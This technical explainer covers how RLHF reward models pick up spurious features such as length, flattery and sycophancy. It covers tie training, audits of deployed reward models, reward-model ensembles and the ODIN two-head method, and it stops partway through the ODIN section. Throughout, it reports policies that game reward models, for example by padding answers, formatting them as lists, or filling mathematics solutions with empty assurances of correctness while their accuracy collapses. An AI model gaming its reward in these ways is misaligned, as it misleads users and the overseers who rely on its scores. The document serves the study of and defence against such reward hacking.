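# Reward-model ensembles and paired reward heads for removing spurious features from human preference data

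## How a reward model learns the wrong features from preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer to a prompt. The language model, called the policy here, is then trained to produce answers that score highly. InstructGPT, in 2022, was an early landmark of the method.

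Preference labels record which answer won, but not why. If winning answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, a reward model can fit the labels partly by rewarding length or flattery. A property that predicts the label without making the answer better is called a spurious feature. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as typical cases. A policy trained on such a score can raise it without improving its answers, which is usually called reward hacking.

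### The reward model and its loss

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to build a reward model. Developers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. In the simplest case the head is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the representation, which is a vector with 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Several heads can use the same vector with very little extra computation.

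The training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x with answers a and b, it sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the labelled pairs. Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. With a linear head, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' representations.

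The loss depends only on the differences between scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged. This is harmless, because the scores of all answers to a prompt shift equally and their ranking stays the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, up to a constant and a scale factor, the loss equals the average divergence between how often one answer beats another in the data and how often the scores imply it should. The average covers only pairs in the data, so the loss does not depend on how the model scores any other pair, or on the reasons behind a choice.

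With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers y has moved from that of a reference model, typically the same language model before this stage. The factor τ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the policy's weights unchanged, drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Both methods favour whatever raises the score. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the score rises because of quality or length.

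### Why the labels carry more than quality

Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater picked GPT-4's answer, which has the right name but is also many times longer, more cautious, and written in GPT-4's style. The label is consistent with a preference for any of these properties, and they remain partly correlated even across thousands of pairs.

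How developers collect the answers can make this worse. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Anything that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using only two models gave the policy more signals to exploit than using a larger pool did, and these extra signals interfered with real improvement.

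Collecting more labels may not stop a reward model from learning the wrong features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They divide an answer's features into a causal part, which determines how good the answer is, and a spurious part. They analyse DPO in a simplified setting where, as with a linear reward head, training reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. They also assume that score gaps are small enough to approximate the logistic curve with a straight line.

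Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. For each pair, let q be the winner's quality minus the loser's and l the winner's length minus the loser's, and write E for an average over all pairs. The weight that training puts on length is then proportional to

E[q²] · E[l] − E[q·l] · E[q].

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean spurious bias. Preferred responses are longer on average, so length predicts which response wins. They call the second term correlation leakage. Differences in quality and length are correlated, so the model puts weight on one that belongs on the other. The model gives length some weight unless the two terms cancel.

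Leakage is easy to overlook because it remains even when a team balances its data so that winners and losers have the same average length. Balancing removes the first term but not the second, a limitation that *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges for its own method of cancelling the mean difference. In the two-feature case, the reward model then learns to penalize length. If better answers tend to be longer, but winners and losers have the same average length, then the longer of two equally good answers must tend to lose.

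The two terms can also cancel for a systematic reason. Suppose raters follow a Bradley-Terry model in quality alone and the network represents quality exactly. By Pukdee and colleagues' result, training on enough data then recovers the raters' true probabilities. These do not depend on length, so the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. The theorem therefore applies where length provides information about the label beyond the network's measure of quality. That happens if raters reward length itself or if the network measures quality imperfectly. Both seem likely in real preference data, but the proof does not establish either.

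Where the terms do not cancel, a larger sample only makes the estimate of the same wrong weight more precise. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall at deployment into two parts. The estimation part shrinks as the sample grows. The shift part depends on the spurious weight and on how far the spurious feature's statistics have moved since training, regardless of sample size. While those statistics stay the same, the spurious weight adds nothing to the shortfall, so the model can do well on held-out comparisons from the same source. Optimising a policy against the score can change the statistics. When the team trained a small neural network on artificial features, its accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as they added ordinary pairs.

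Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that have equal true value but differ in spurious features, with a coin toss deciding which answer counts as the winner. On such a pair q is zero, and the coin toss makes l average to zero, so ties add nothing to the association between length and winning. They do push the two scores together, because a confident wrong guess raises the loss by more than a confident right guess lowers it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that this push is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap in score between the tied answers, and that it disappears once the scores are equal.

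According to the theory, if a quarter of the data are ties, and spurious features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, the spurious weight falls to at most 37.5% of its former size, assuming equal variance in every spurious direction. In the neural network, the same share of ties raised accuracy on the reversed pairs from about 25% to about 70%.

The first team tested a language model on a synthetic task of choosing between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy with the correlation intact, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed. DPO with ties reached 92%, 83% and 87%. *Selective Tie Learning* found that accuracy depends considerably on which ties are used. On a hotel task with the correlation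 reversed, using the 500 ties with the largest score gaps gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

In all these experiments, the researchers control the spurious features. On natural data, someone has to confirm that two answers are equally good, and both papers leave open how to construct reliable ties. Participants in a comment exchange on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* agreed on a further limit. If the best available test of equality is whether two answers look equally good on careful reading, ties can reduce the weight a model puts on looking good at a glance, but not the weight it puts on looking good on careful reading.

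### Five reward models under test

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how much these problems persist in reward models that people use. They tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from AllenAI, and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems. The reward model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either left at its normal length, about 170 words on average, or padded to about 480. Padding should not affect the choice. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was its normal length, but picked it at a high rate when it was padded. Several of the newer models sometimes made the opposite error, scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers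 had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. The balanced-length case above would produce this pattern, though the audit did not trace the cause.

The models also penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". All five scored a blunt wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge, which is the opposite of the ranking needed to train an honest assistant. The position of the correct answer in a list of options also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

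To measure sycophancy, the team added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions where the reward model ranked the right answer first without a suggestion, so if it then favoured the user's wrong answer, the suggestion had changed a correct ranking. They also tested whether the reward model favoured a particular prose style by correlating the reward with how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others.

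| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer (ideal 0%) | Favours the user's correct answer (ideal 100%) | Average strength of correlation with a model's style (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.10 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.09 |

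Even the best of the five followed a wrong suggestion almost a quarter of the time. The style correlations are weak on average, but for individual language models they reach 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias. They averaged the internal representations of verbose answers and of concise ones, took the difference as the "length direction", and subtracted that direction before the head computed its score. In the DeBERTa model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-n with 64 candidates per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Similar subtractions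 reduced the penalty on hedging and, for three of the models, the effect of position.

The repair failed for sycophancy because the team could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. Agreement and correctness overlap in the representation, so a single subtraction removes some of both.

### Two functions, one loss

Developers can also try to separate the features during training. They write the score as a sum of two functions, r = f + g, where f is meant to capture quality and g the spurious features. After training, they discard g and optimise the policy against f alone.

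The Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to bring this about, because it depends only on the sum f + g. If we add any function h of the prompt and answer to f and subtract it from g, the sum stays the same, and so do every preference probability and the loss.

A small example shows how much is at stake. Answer A has quality 1 and length 4, and answer B has quality 2 and length 1. The learned score is quality plus half of length. A then scores 3 and B scores 2.5, so the model gives A a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 of winning. Here are four ways of dividing that score:

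| First function (kept) | Second function (thrown away) | Preference of the first function |
|---|---|---|
| quality | half of length | B by 1 |
| quality + half of length | zero | A by 0.5 |
| half of the whole score | half of the whole score | A by 0.25 |
| quality − length | 1.5 × length | B by 4 |

If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.47 in every row. Yet best-of-n on these two answers would return B under the first and last divisions and A under the other two. More generally, if the kept function is quality plus t times length, A leads by 3t − 1, so the preferred answer changes at t = 1/3. The labels provide no basis for choosing t.

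Shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Moving an amount that varies by answer from one reward function to the other is also harmless, but only while both functions are in use. Once developers discard one, what the policy learns depends on how the reward was divided between them.

Gradient descent alone does not find the right division either. Two linear heads whose outputs are added together receive identical gradients at every step, because a small change to either one has the same effect on the sum. The difference between their weights therefore stays at its initial value. If both start near zero, each ends up with about half of the quality signal and half of the length signal, as the third row of the table shows.

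*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which raters do not attend fully to what they compare and fall back on defaults. Proposition 3 shows that comparison data alone cannot separate the reward from the raters' attention and defaults, because different combinations of the three fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind, a larger network or a Bayesian prior over rewards does not resolve the ambiguity.

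Preference labels alone can't determine how to divide a reward score between two functions. The division needs something more, which could be a measurement of the spurious feature, such as a word count, a second label that records what the rater was judging, or a restriction on what one of the functions can represent. Tie training corrects the whole score instead of dividing it, but it also needs outside information, namely a judgement that two answers are equally good. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same preference labels has none of these additions, and can help only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

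## Ensembles of reward models trained on the same labels

To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models separately on the same preference labels and combine their scores into one. Each model has to fit the labels by itself, and developers keep all the models, so they don't have to split a score into a part they keep and a part they discard. They also don't need to name or measure the spurious feature. They rely on the models making different mistakes, so that an answer that exploits one model's error gets an ordinary score from the others.

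In the linear case above, the weight on length depends on the data and on how the network represents quality, but not on the random seed. This suggests that ensemble members with the same data and representation will give length roughly the same weight, and so will their average. Averaging removes only what varies between members, so its benefit depends heavily on how the developers make them differ.

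### Where the variation comes from

The ensemble that needs the least compute puts several heads on one backbone, the pretrained network that computes the shared representation. Each head starts from its own random weights and has its own Bradley-Terry loss. Linear heads on a frozen backbone differ little, because logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights has a single best solution, and every head reaches it if training runs long enough. Many developers therefore use small nonlinear networks as heads. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward scores, also adds a penalty to the training loss for how far each head moves from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another.

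Teams can also build an ensemble by fine-tuning the whole network several times from one pretrained model, with a new random seed each time, but this takes more compute and memory. To save memory, some teams train only LoRA adapters, which are small additions to each layer's weights, with a separate set for each member.

Pretraining several networks from scratch is the option that requires the most compute. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from T5, a family of Google language models, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined each network's initial weights and which sample of the pretraining text it was trained on. Such networks can represent the same answer differently, so even their systematic errors may differ.

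### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the members' scores is to take their mean. The median reduces the effect of a single extreme score, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. Another rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which lowers the score of any answer that the members score differently.

Most of these rules make sense only if the members' scores share a common zero. As the previous section explained, a reward model can add any amount that depends only on the prompt to its scores without changing its loss, and each member may add a different amount. Suppose one member gives answers A and B the scores 1 and −1, and a second gives them −2 and 2. The minimum is −2 for A and −1 for B, so B wins. If the second member added 10 to both of its scores, making them 8 and 12, the minimum would be 1 for A and −1 for B, and A would win, although neither member's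 preferences had changed. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the offsets shift the mean score of every answer to the prompt equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero by adding a small term to the loss:

η · average of (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))², with η = 0.01.

This term pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite values, such as 1.5 and −1.5, so all members end up centred near zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without it, members can seem to disagree strongly about an answer when only their offsets differ.

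The table shows how five ensemble members score three invented answers to one prompt. The members' scores share a common zero, and the standard deviation uses n − 1 in the denominator.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 3.0, −1.0, −1.2, −0.8, −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Padded, true value 0 | 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.84 |
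| Sound, true value 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

Used alone, the first member would choose the off-topic answer, which it scores at 3.0. All four rules reject that answer, and the penalty for disagreement makes the rejection clearer. But all five members overrate the padded answer by about 2. Because they agree closely, the penalty subtracts only 0.16, and the padded answer beats the sound one by 1 under every rule. Eisenstein and colleagues show real outputs of both types, an off-topic reply that one reward model scored highly and a long, unresponsive reply that all of them scored highly.

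### From simulated to human labels

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the worst case and a score weighted by uncertainty, and argued that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Their preference labels came from a simulated rater, which let them measure the true reward exactly but also meant that anything the rater rewarded counted as quality. The study therefore cannot show what happens when human raters reward length or confidence in addition to quality.

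Eisenstein's team used human preference labels for two of their three tasks. The first task used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, and the second used dialogues in which raters chose the more helpful reply. For the third, the reward came from a classifier that predicted whether a summary of a news article was consistent with it. For each task and model size, the team fine-tuned the five pretrained networks with five seeds each, which gave 25 reward models.

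These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The 25 largest TL;DR models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing among many new summaries. Two of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they came from the same pretrained network, and in 40% if they did not.

Each model also scored its own choices too highly. In best-of-n with 64 candidates, the chosen summary scored on average 2.21 higher than a random one under the model that chose it. The gain was 1.96 under other models from the same pretrained network and 1.68 under models from different pretrained networks. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretrained network or one fine-tuning run, which is the part that an ensemble can remove. Scoring with models that shared a pretrained network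 exposed less than half of this part, because those models had some of the same errors.

The team then built ensembles of five reward models and measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy. The table gives these win rates for answers chosen by mean score, from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
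|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both types of ensemble beat the average single model in every row, and separate pretraining helped more. On TL;DR, one model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as an ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million each. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference. For the largest separately pretrained models on TL;DR, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models.

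The T5 evaluator that produced these win rates was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share their errors. The team therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these data. Ensembles again had higher win rates than single models on both tasks. Pretraining the members separately gave a significant further advantage on TL;DR, but not on dialogue.

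Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and in this setting ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. With the smallest TL;DR reward models, reducing the weight τ of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, which let the policy move further, lowered the evaluator's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy trained against a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it trained against five separately pretrained ones. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the evaluator's score, from 0.96 to 2.37 for the separately pretrained ensemble. However, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

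### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, both for three of the five members and for the ensemble. In the preference data it was about 8%.
- TL;DR summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that TL;DR summaries copied from the post also doubled in length.
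- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers in the article.

The two summarization tasks pushed length in opposite directions. Raters of Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer ones, and every reward model learned this preference. On the news task, every consistency classifier rewarded very short summaries, which make few claims and so contain few errors. Ensembles gave only small improvements on the news task, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein's team suspect that all the models had found the same simple strategy.

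The lists are harder to explain. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so the average difference between the two did not favour them. Lists might accompany something else that raters liked, as in the correlation leakage described earlier. The reward models might also have extrapolated in the same wrong way to replies unlike any in the training data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The team point out that ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well enough to be useful near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Strong optimisation can move a policy into that region.

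### How much correlated members can add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what an ensemble can gain when its members' errors are correlated. Write each member's score as the true quality plus an error, and divide the error into a part c that all members share and a part u that belongs to one member. For J members with independent parts u of equal variance, the error of the mean score has variance

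Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

The average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, which measures how much they disagree, is

Var(u) · (J − 1) / J.

Adding members to the ensemble reduces the contribution of u but does not change c. Disagreement between members does not depend on c. In the earlier example, the padded answer had a c of about 2 and very small values of u, so subtracting the standard deviation hardly changed its score.

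Suppose each member's error is the sum of c, which all members share, and u, which is independent for each member. If c and u both have a variance of 1, the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5. One member has an error variance of 2, the mean of five has a variance of 1.2, and adding more members cannot bring the variance below 1. In general, averaging J members whose errors have correlation ρ reduces the variance as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2.

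The paper also connects this variance to the strength of optimisation. Suppose best-of-n chooses among K answers by their mean score. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, and leaving aside any offset common to all answers to the prompt, the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2 · v · log K),

where v is the variance of the mean's error. In the example, going from one member to five lowers this bound by 23%. Drawing about 100 answers instead of 16 raises it back to where it was. The formula gives an upper limit, and in the authors' simulations the actual excess never came to more than 56% of it. But it shows why a modest reduction in error can disappear under a longer search.

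No analysis of the members' scores can reveal the error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h of the answer that averages zero over the candidates, adding it to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error. The scores stay the same, so we cannot tell from them whether h is part of the quality or a shared mistake. Dividing a reward between two functions creates a similar ambiguity, and resolving either ambiguity requires outside information.

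A measure of quality from outside the ensemble can help reveal errors that all members share. However, subtracting it from each member's score makes any independent errors in the measure look like shared errors of the members. The subtraction also cancels any errors that the measure has in common with the members, which makes the ensemble look better than it is. The T5 evaluator in *Helping or Herding?* was at risk of having the same errors as the ensemble, which may be why PaLM 2 detected more hacking. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem in theory, but two learned evaluators that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

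One test of ensembles used five evaluators and school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and at least one was correct on about 37% of the 120 test problems. Selecting solutions by the mean of the five evaluators' scores gave a correct solution on 10% of the problems. Four other ways of combining the scores came within a percentage point of that, and none differed reliably from the mean. These were taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement, weighting by the error covariance, and a method designed to correct for shared confounders. The five evaluators together selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so the test may have missed differences that would appear with a stronger model.

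*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows the consequence of shared errors in a longer training run. The evaluators were language models asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". They had the same role as reward models, though they were not trained on preference labels. With one evaluator, a policy trained on school mathematics improved at first, but later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

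The pair then averaged four evaluators from different developers, which differ more than evaluators trained with different seeds. The reward curve became smoother, but the collapse still happened because the policy had found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer on some training problems worked better. Accuracy remained stable when it saw the answer on 10% of the problems and declined slightly when it saw only 1%. This remedy is hard to apply to ordinary preference data because open-ended requests seldom have a known answer.

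### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, and much recent work tries to get the same benefit with less. *RewardUQ* compares four approaches: nonlinear heads on one backbone, LoRA adapters, random dropout of parts of the representation, and a Bayesian linear head, which derives uncertainty from the spread of the training data. Each gives a score and a margin of error. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores do not overlap, and it rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

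No approach was best across all three training datasets and all models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the approach. Heads on a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

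The better starting points came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose members often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer in the audit by Fein and colleagues. Heads trained on such a backbone all share its poor representations, so higher benchmark accuracy need not make their errors more independent. The comparison involved no policy training, so it also does not show whether better uncertainty estimates on fixed comparisons would reduce reward hacking.

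Another way to save computation is to average the members' weights instead of their scores, which leaves a single network to run. Ramé and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as WARM (weight averaged reward models). For linear heads on one representation, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. For whole networks it only approximates that result, and it works only if the members are similar enough, usually because they started from the same pretrained model. That requirement limits their diversity. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested a weight-averaged reward model in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) and found that training still amplified an irrelevant feature they had tied to answer quality.

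Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a single network in *UMM-RM*. They make eight copies, called experts, of its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each piece of text. After training the network on preference data, they average the eight experts into one. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs determines the other weights.

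They compared the merged model with WARM and with ensembles of four reward models, combined by the three rules Coste's team had studied. The policy and reward models had 1.1 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference for true quality. The versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher reference scores than the ensembles and WARM. The merged model ran as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

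The evidence that it prevents reward hacking is weaker, so its clearest advantage over the mean ensemble is speed. The reference scores still fell after their peak, though less than with an ordinary reward model, and the reference model was trained on the same preference data as the models being tested. GPT-4.1 nano, a separate judge, also compared the final policies. The policy from the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the one from the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied on the rest. The policy from the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

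Some of the baselines were also poor. The ordinary reward model was right on 44.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so an improvement over it is weak evidence of how the method would compare with a well-trained reward model.

### Training the members to disagree

In all these methods, diversity comes from chance or from the design of the network, and the loss does not encourage members to rely on different features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which builds that encouragement into training for data that several rules explain equally well. Suppose every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get every label right by using either the animal or the background. An ordinary ensemble does not separate these possibilities. In a small artificial task with three informative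 inputs, independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

DivDis trains several heads on one backbone and uses two sets of data. On the labelled photographs, each head has to predict the correct label. On a further set without labels, which includes some cows on sand and camels on grass, the loss pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. It does so by penalising their mutual information,

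KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) ),

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the predictions of two heads. This quantity is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree on half of the photographs, and their mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could then reverse another head's predictions while relying on the same feature. An optional further term keeps each head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

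To choose a head, DivDis obtains labels for the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, then keeps the head that gets the most right. The experiments generally used two heads and 16 such labels.

The main test used pictures of birds, and in the training set every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Letting the ensemble use the extra labels to choose its better member raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came from making the heads differ. DivDis did less well on a standard dataset of celebrity faces, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A competing method reached 81.1% there when its developers could tune it on that group, and 40.6% when they could not.

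These experiments used image and text classifiers. The team did not train a reward model or optimise a policy against one, so the results do not establish that DivDis would reduce reward hacking. A version for preferences would need ordinary comparisons as its labelled data. Its unlabelled data would have to include pairs in which the worse answer has more of the spurious feature, such as a short good answer and a long poor one. Answers from an already optimised policy might provide such pairs. Raters would then judge the pairs on which the heads differed most.

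Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not separate if only one function can fit the training labels well. In the bird pictures, the background alone predicts every label, but length alone only partly predicts preferences, so a head that relied on length alone would have a clearly higher loss than one that also used quality. If giving length some weight improves the fit, every head that fits the data closely will give it a similar weight, and pushing the heads apart will make some of them fit worse. DivDis seems better suited to features on which the comparisons provide little evidence either way. The list format may be one of these, since it was about equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

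The final choice also depends on the raters. Suppose two heads disagree on 16 pairs, one head is right on all of them, and each rater's label has an independent 70% chance of being correct. The labels would then favour the better head about 95% of the time, counting ties as half. But if the raters' mistakes have a common cause, such as a tendency to prefer padded answers, their labels would favour the head that rewards padding, and collecting more labels from them would make that wrong choice more likely.

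## ODIN: a quality head and a length head on one network

Length is an easy spurious feature to measure because a program can count the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this count to divide a reward model's score between two heads. The quality head is meant to score the content, and the length head is meant to capture the reward that comes from length. After training, *ODIN* discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

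Chen and colleagues start from a known result about generative models, that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some assumption about the model and the data. They therefore consider the case in which every head but one has its own training signal. Length is the only feature they measure, so they tie one head to the token count, which supplies outside information that preference labels lack, and use a second head for everything else.

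### The training loss

Both heads are linear and use the same representation h of the prompt and answer:

r_Q(x, y) = w_Q · h(x, y) and r_L(x, y) = w_L · h(x, y),

where w_Q and w_L are the two weight vectors. The first part of the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of the two scores:

average of −log σ( r_Q(x, winner) + r_L(x, winner) − r_Q(x, loser) − r_L(x, loser) ).

In the preprint, *ODIN* (2024), the team suggests that two heads should have better capacity than a single one. They don't, because

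w_Q · h + w_L · h = (w_Q + w_L) · h,

and the right-hand side is one linear head. Any ranking that the two heads produce together, a single head can produce too. As the first section showed, this loss is also the same for every way of dividing the score. All of the separation has to come from the terms that Chen and colleagues add.

The most important of these is the length term. Write n(y) for the number of tokens in answer y and corr for the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The length term is

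|corr(r_Q, n)| − corr(r_L, n).

This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score has a perfect positive one. Because of the absolute value, the quality head is penalised for favouring either short or long answers. The two parts of the loss treat the heads differently, so the heads no longer receive identical gradients and training can make them differ. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so the network can lower the penalty only by changing what the quality scores depend on.

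The training code computes each correlation over the current batch of 128 examples. An even split across the team's eight GPUs would leave 16 examples on each, too few for a stable correlation, so the code first collects the scores and lengths from all eight. The measured correlation is still noisy. If scores had no relation to length, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.09 in a batch of 128 answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training on batches makes perfect decorrelation hard to reach.

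ODIN then adds an orthogonality term, |w_Q · w_L|, which is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. This term is meant to make the network store quality and length in separate directions of the representation. However, perpendicular weights do not guarantee uncorrelated scores. Suppose the quality head uses only the first entry of h and the length head only the second. The weight vectors are perpendicular, but if the two entries have a correlation of 0.6 across answers, so do the two scores. The orthogonality term can therefore help only in combination with the length term, and only because training updates the whole network and so can change the representation.

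The two added terms also have an unwanted solution. If w_Q is zero, every quality score is zero, which has no relation to length, and a zero vector counts as perpendicular to any other. The length head could then carry the whole preference signal, and discarding it would leave nothing to train the policy on. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as a direction multiplied by a size:

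w = g · v / ‖v‖.

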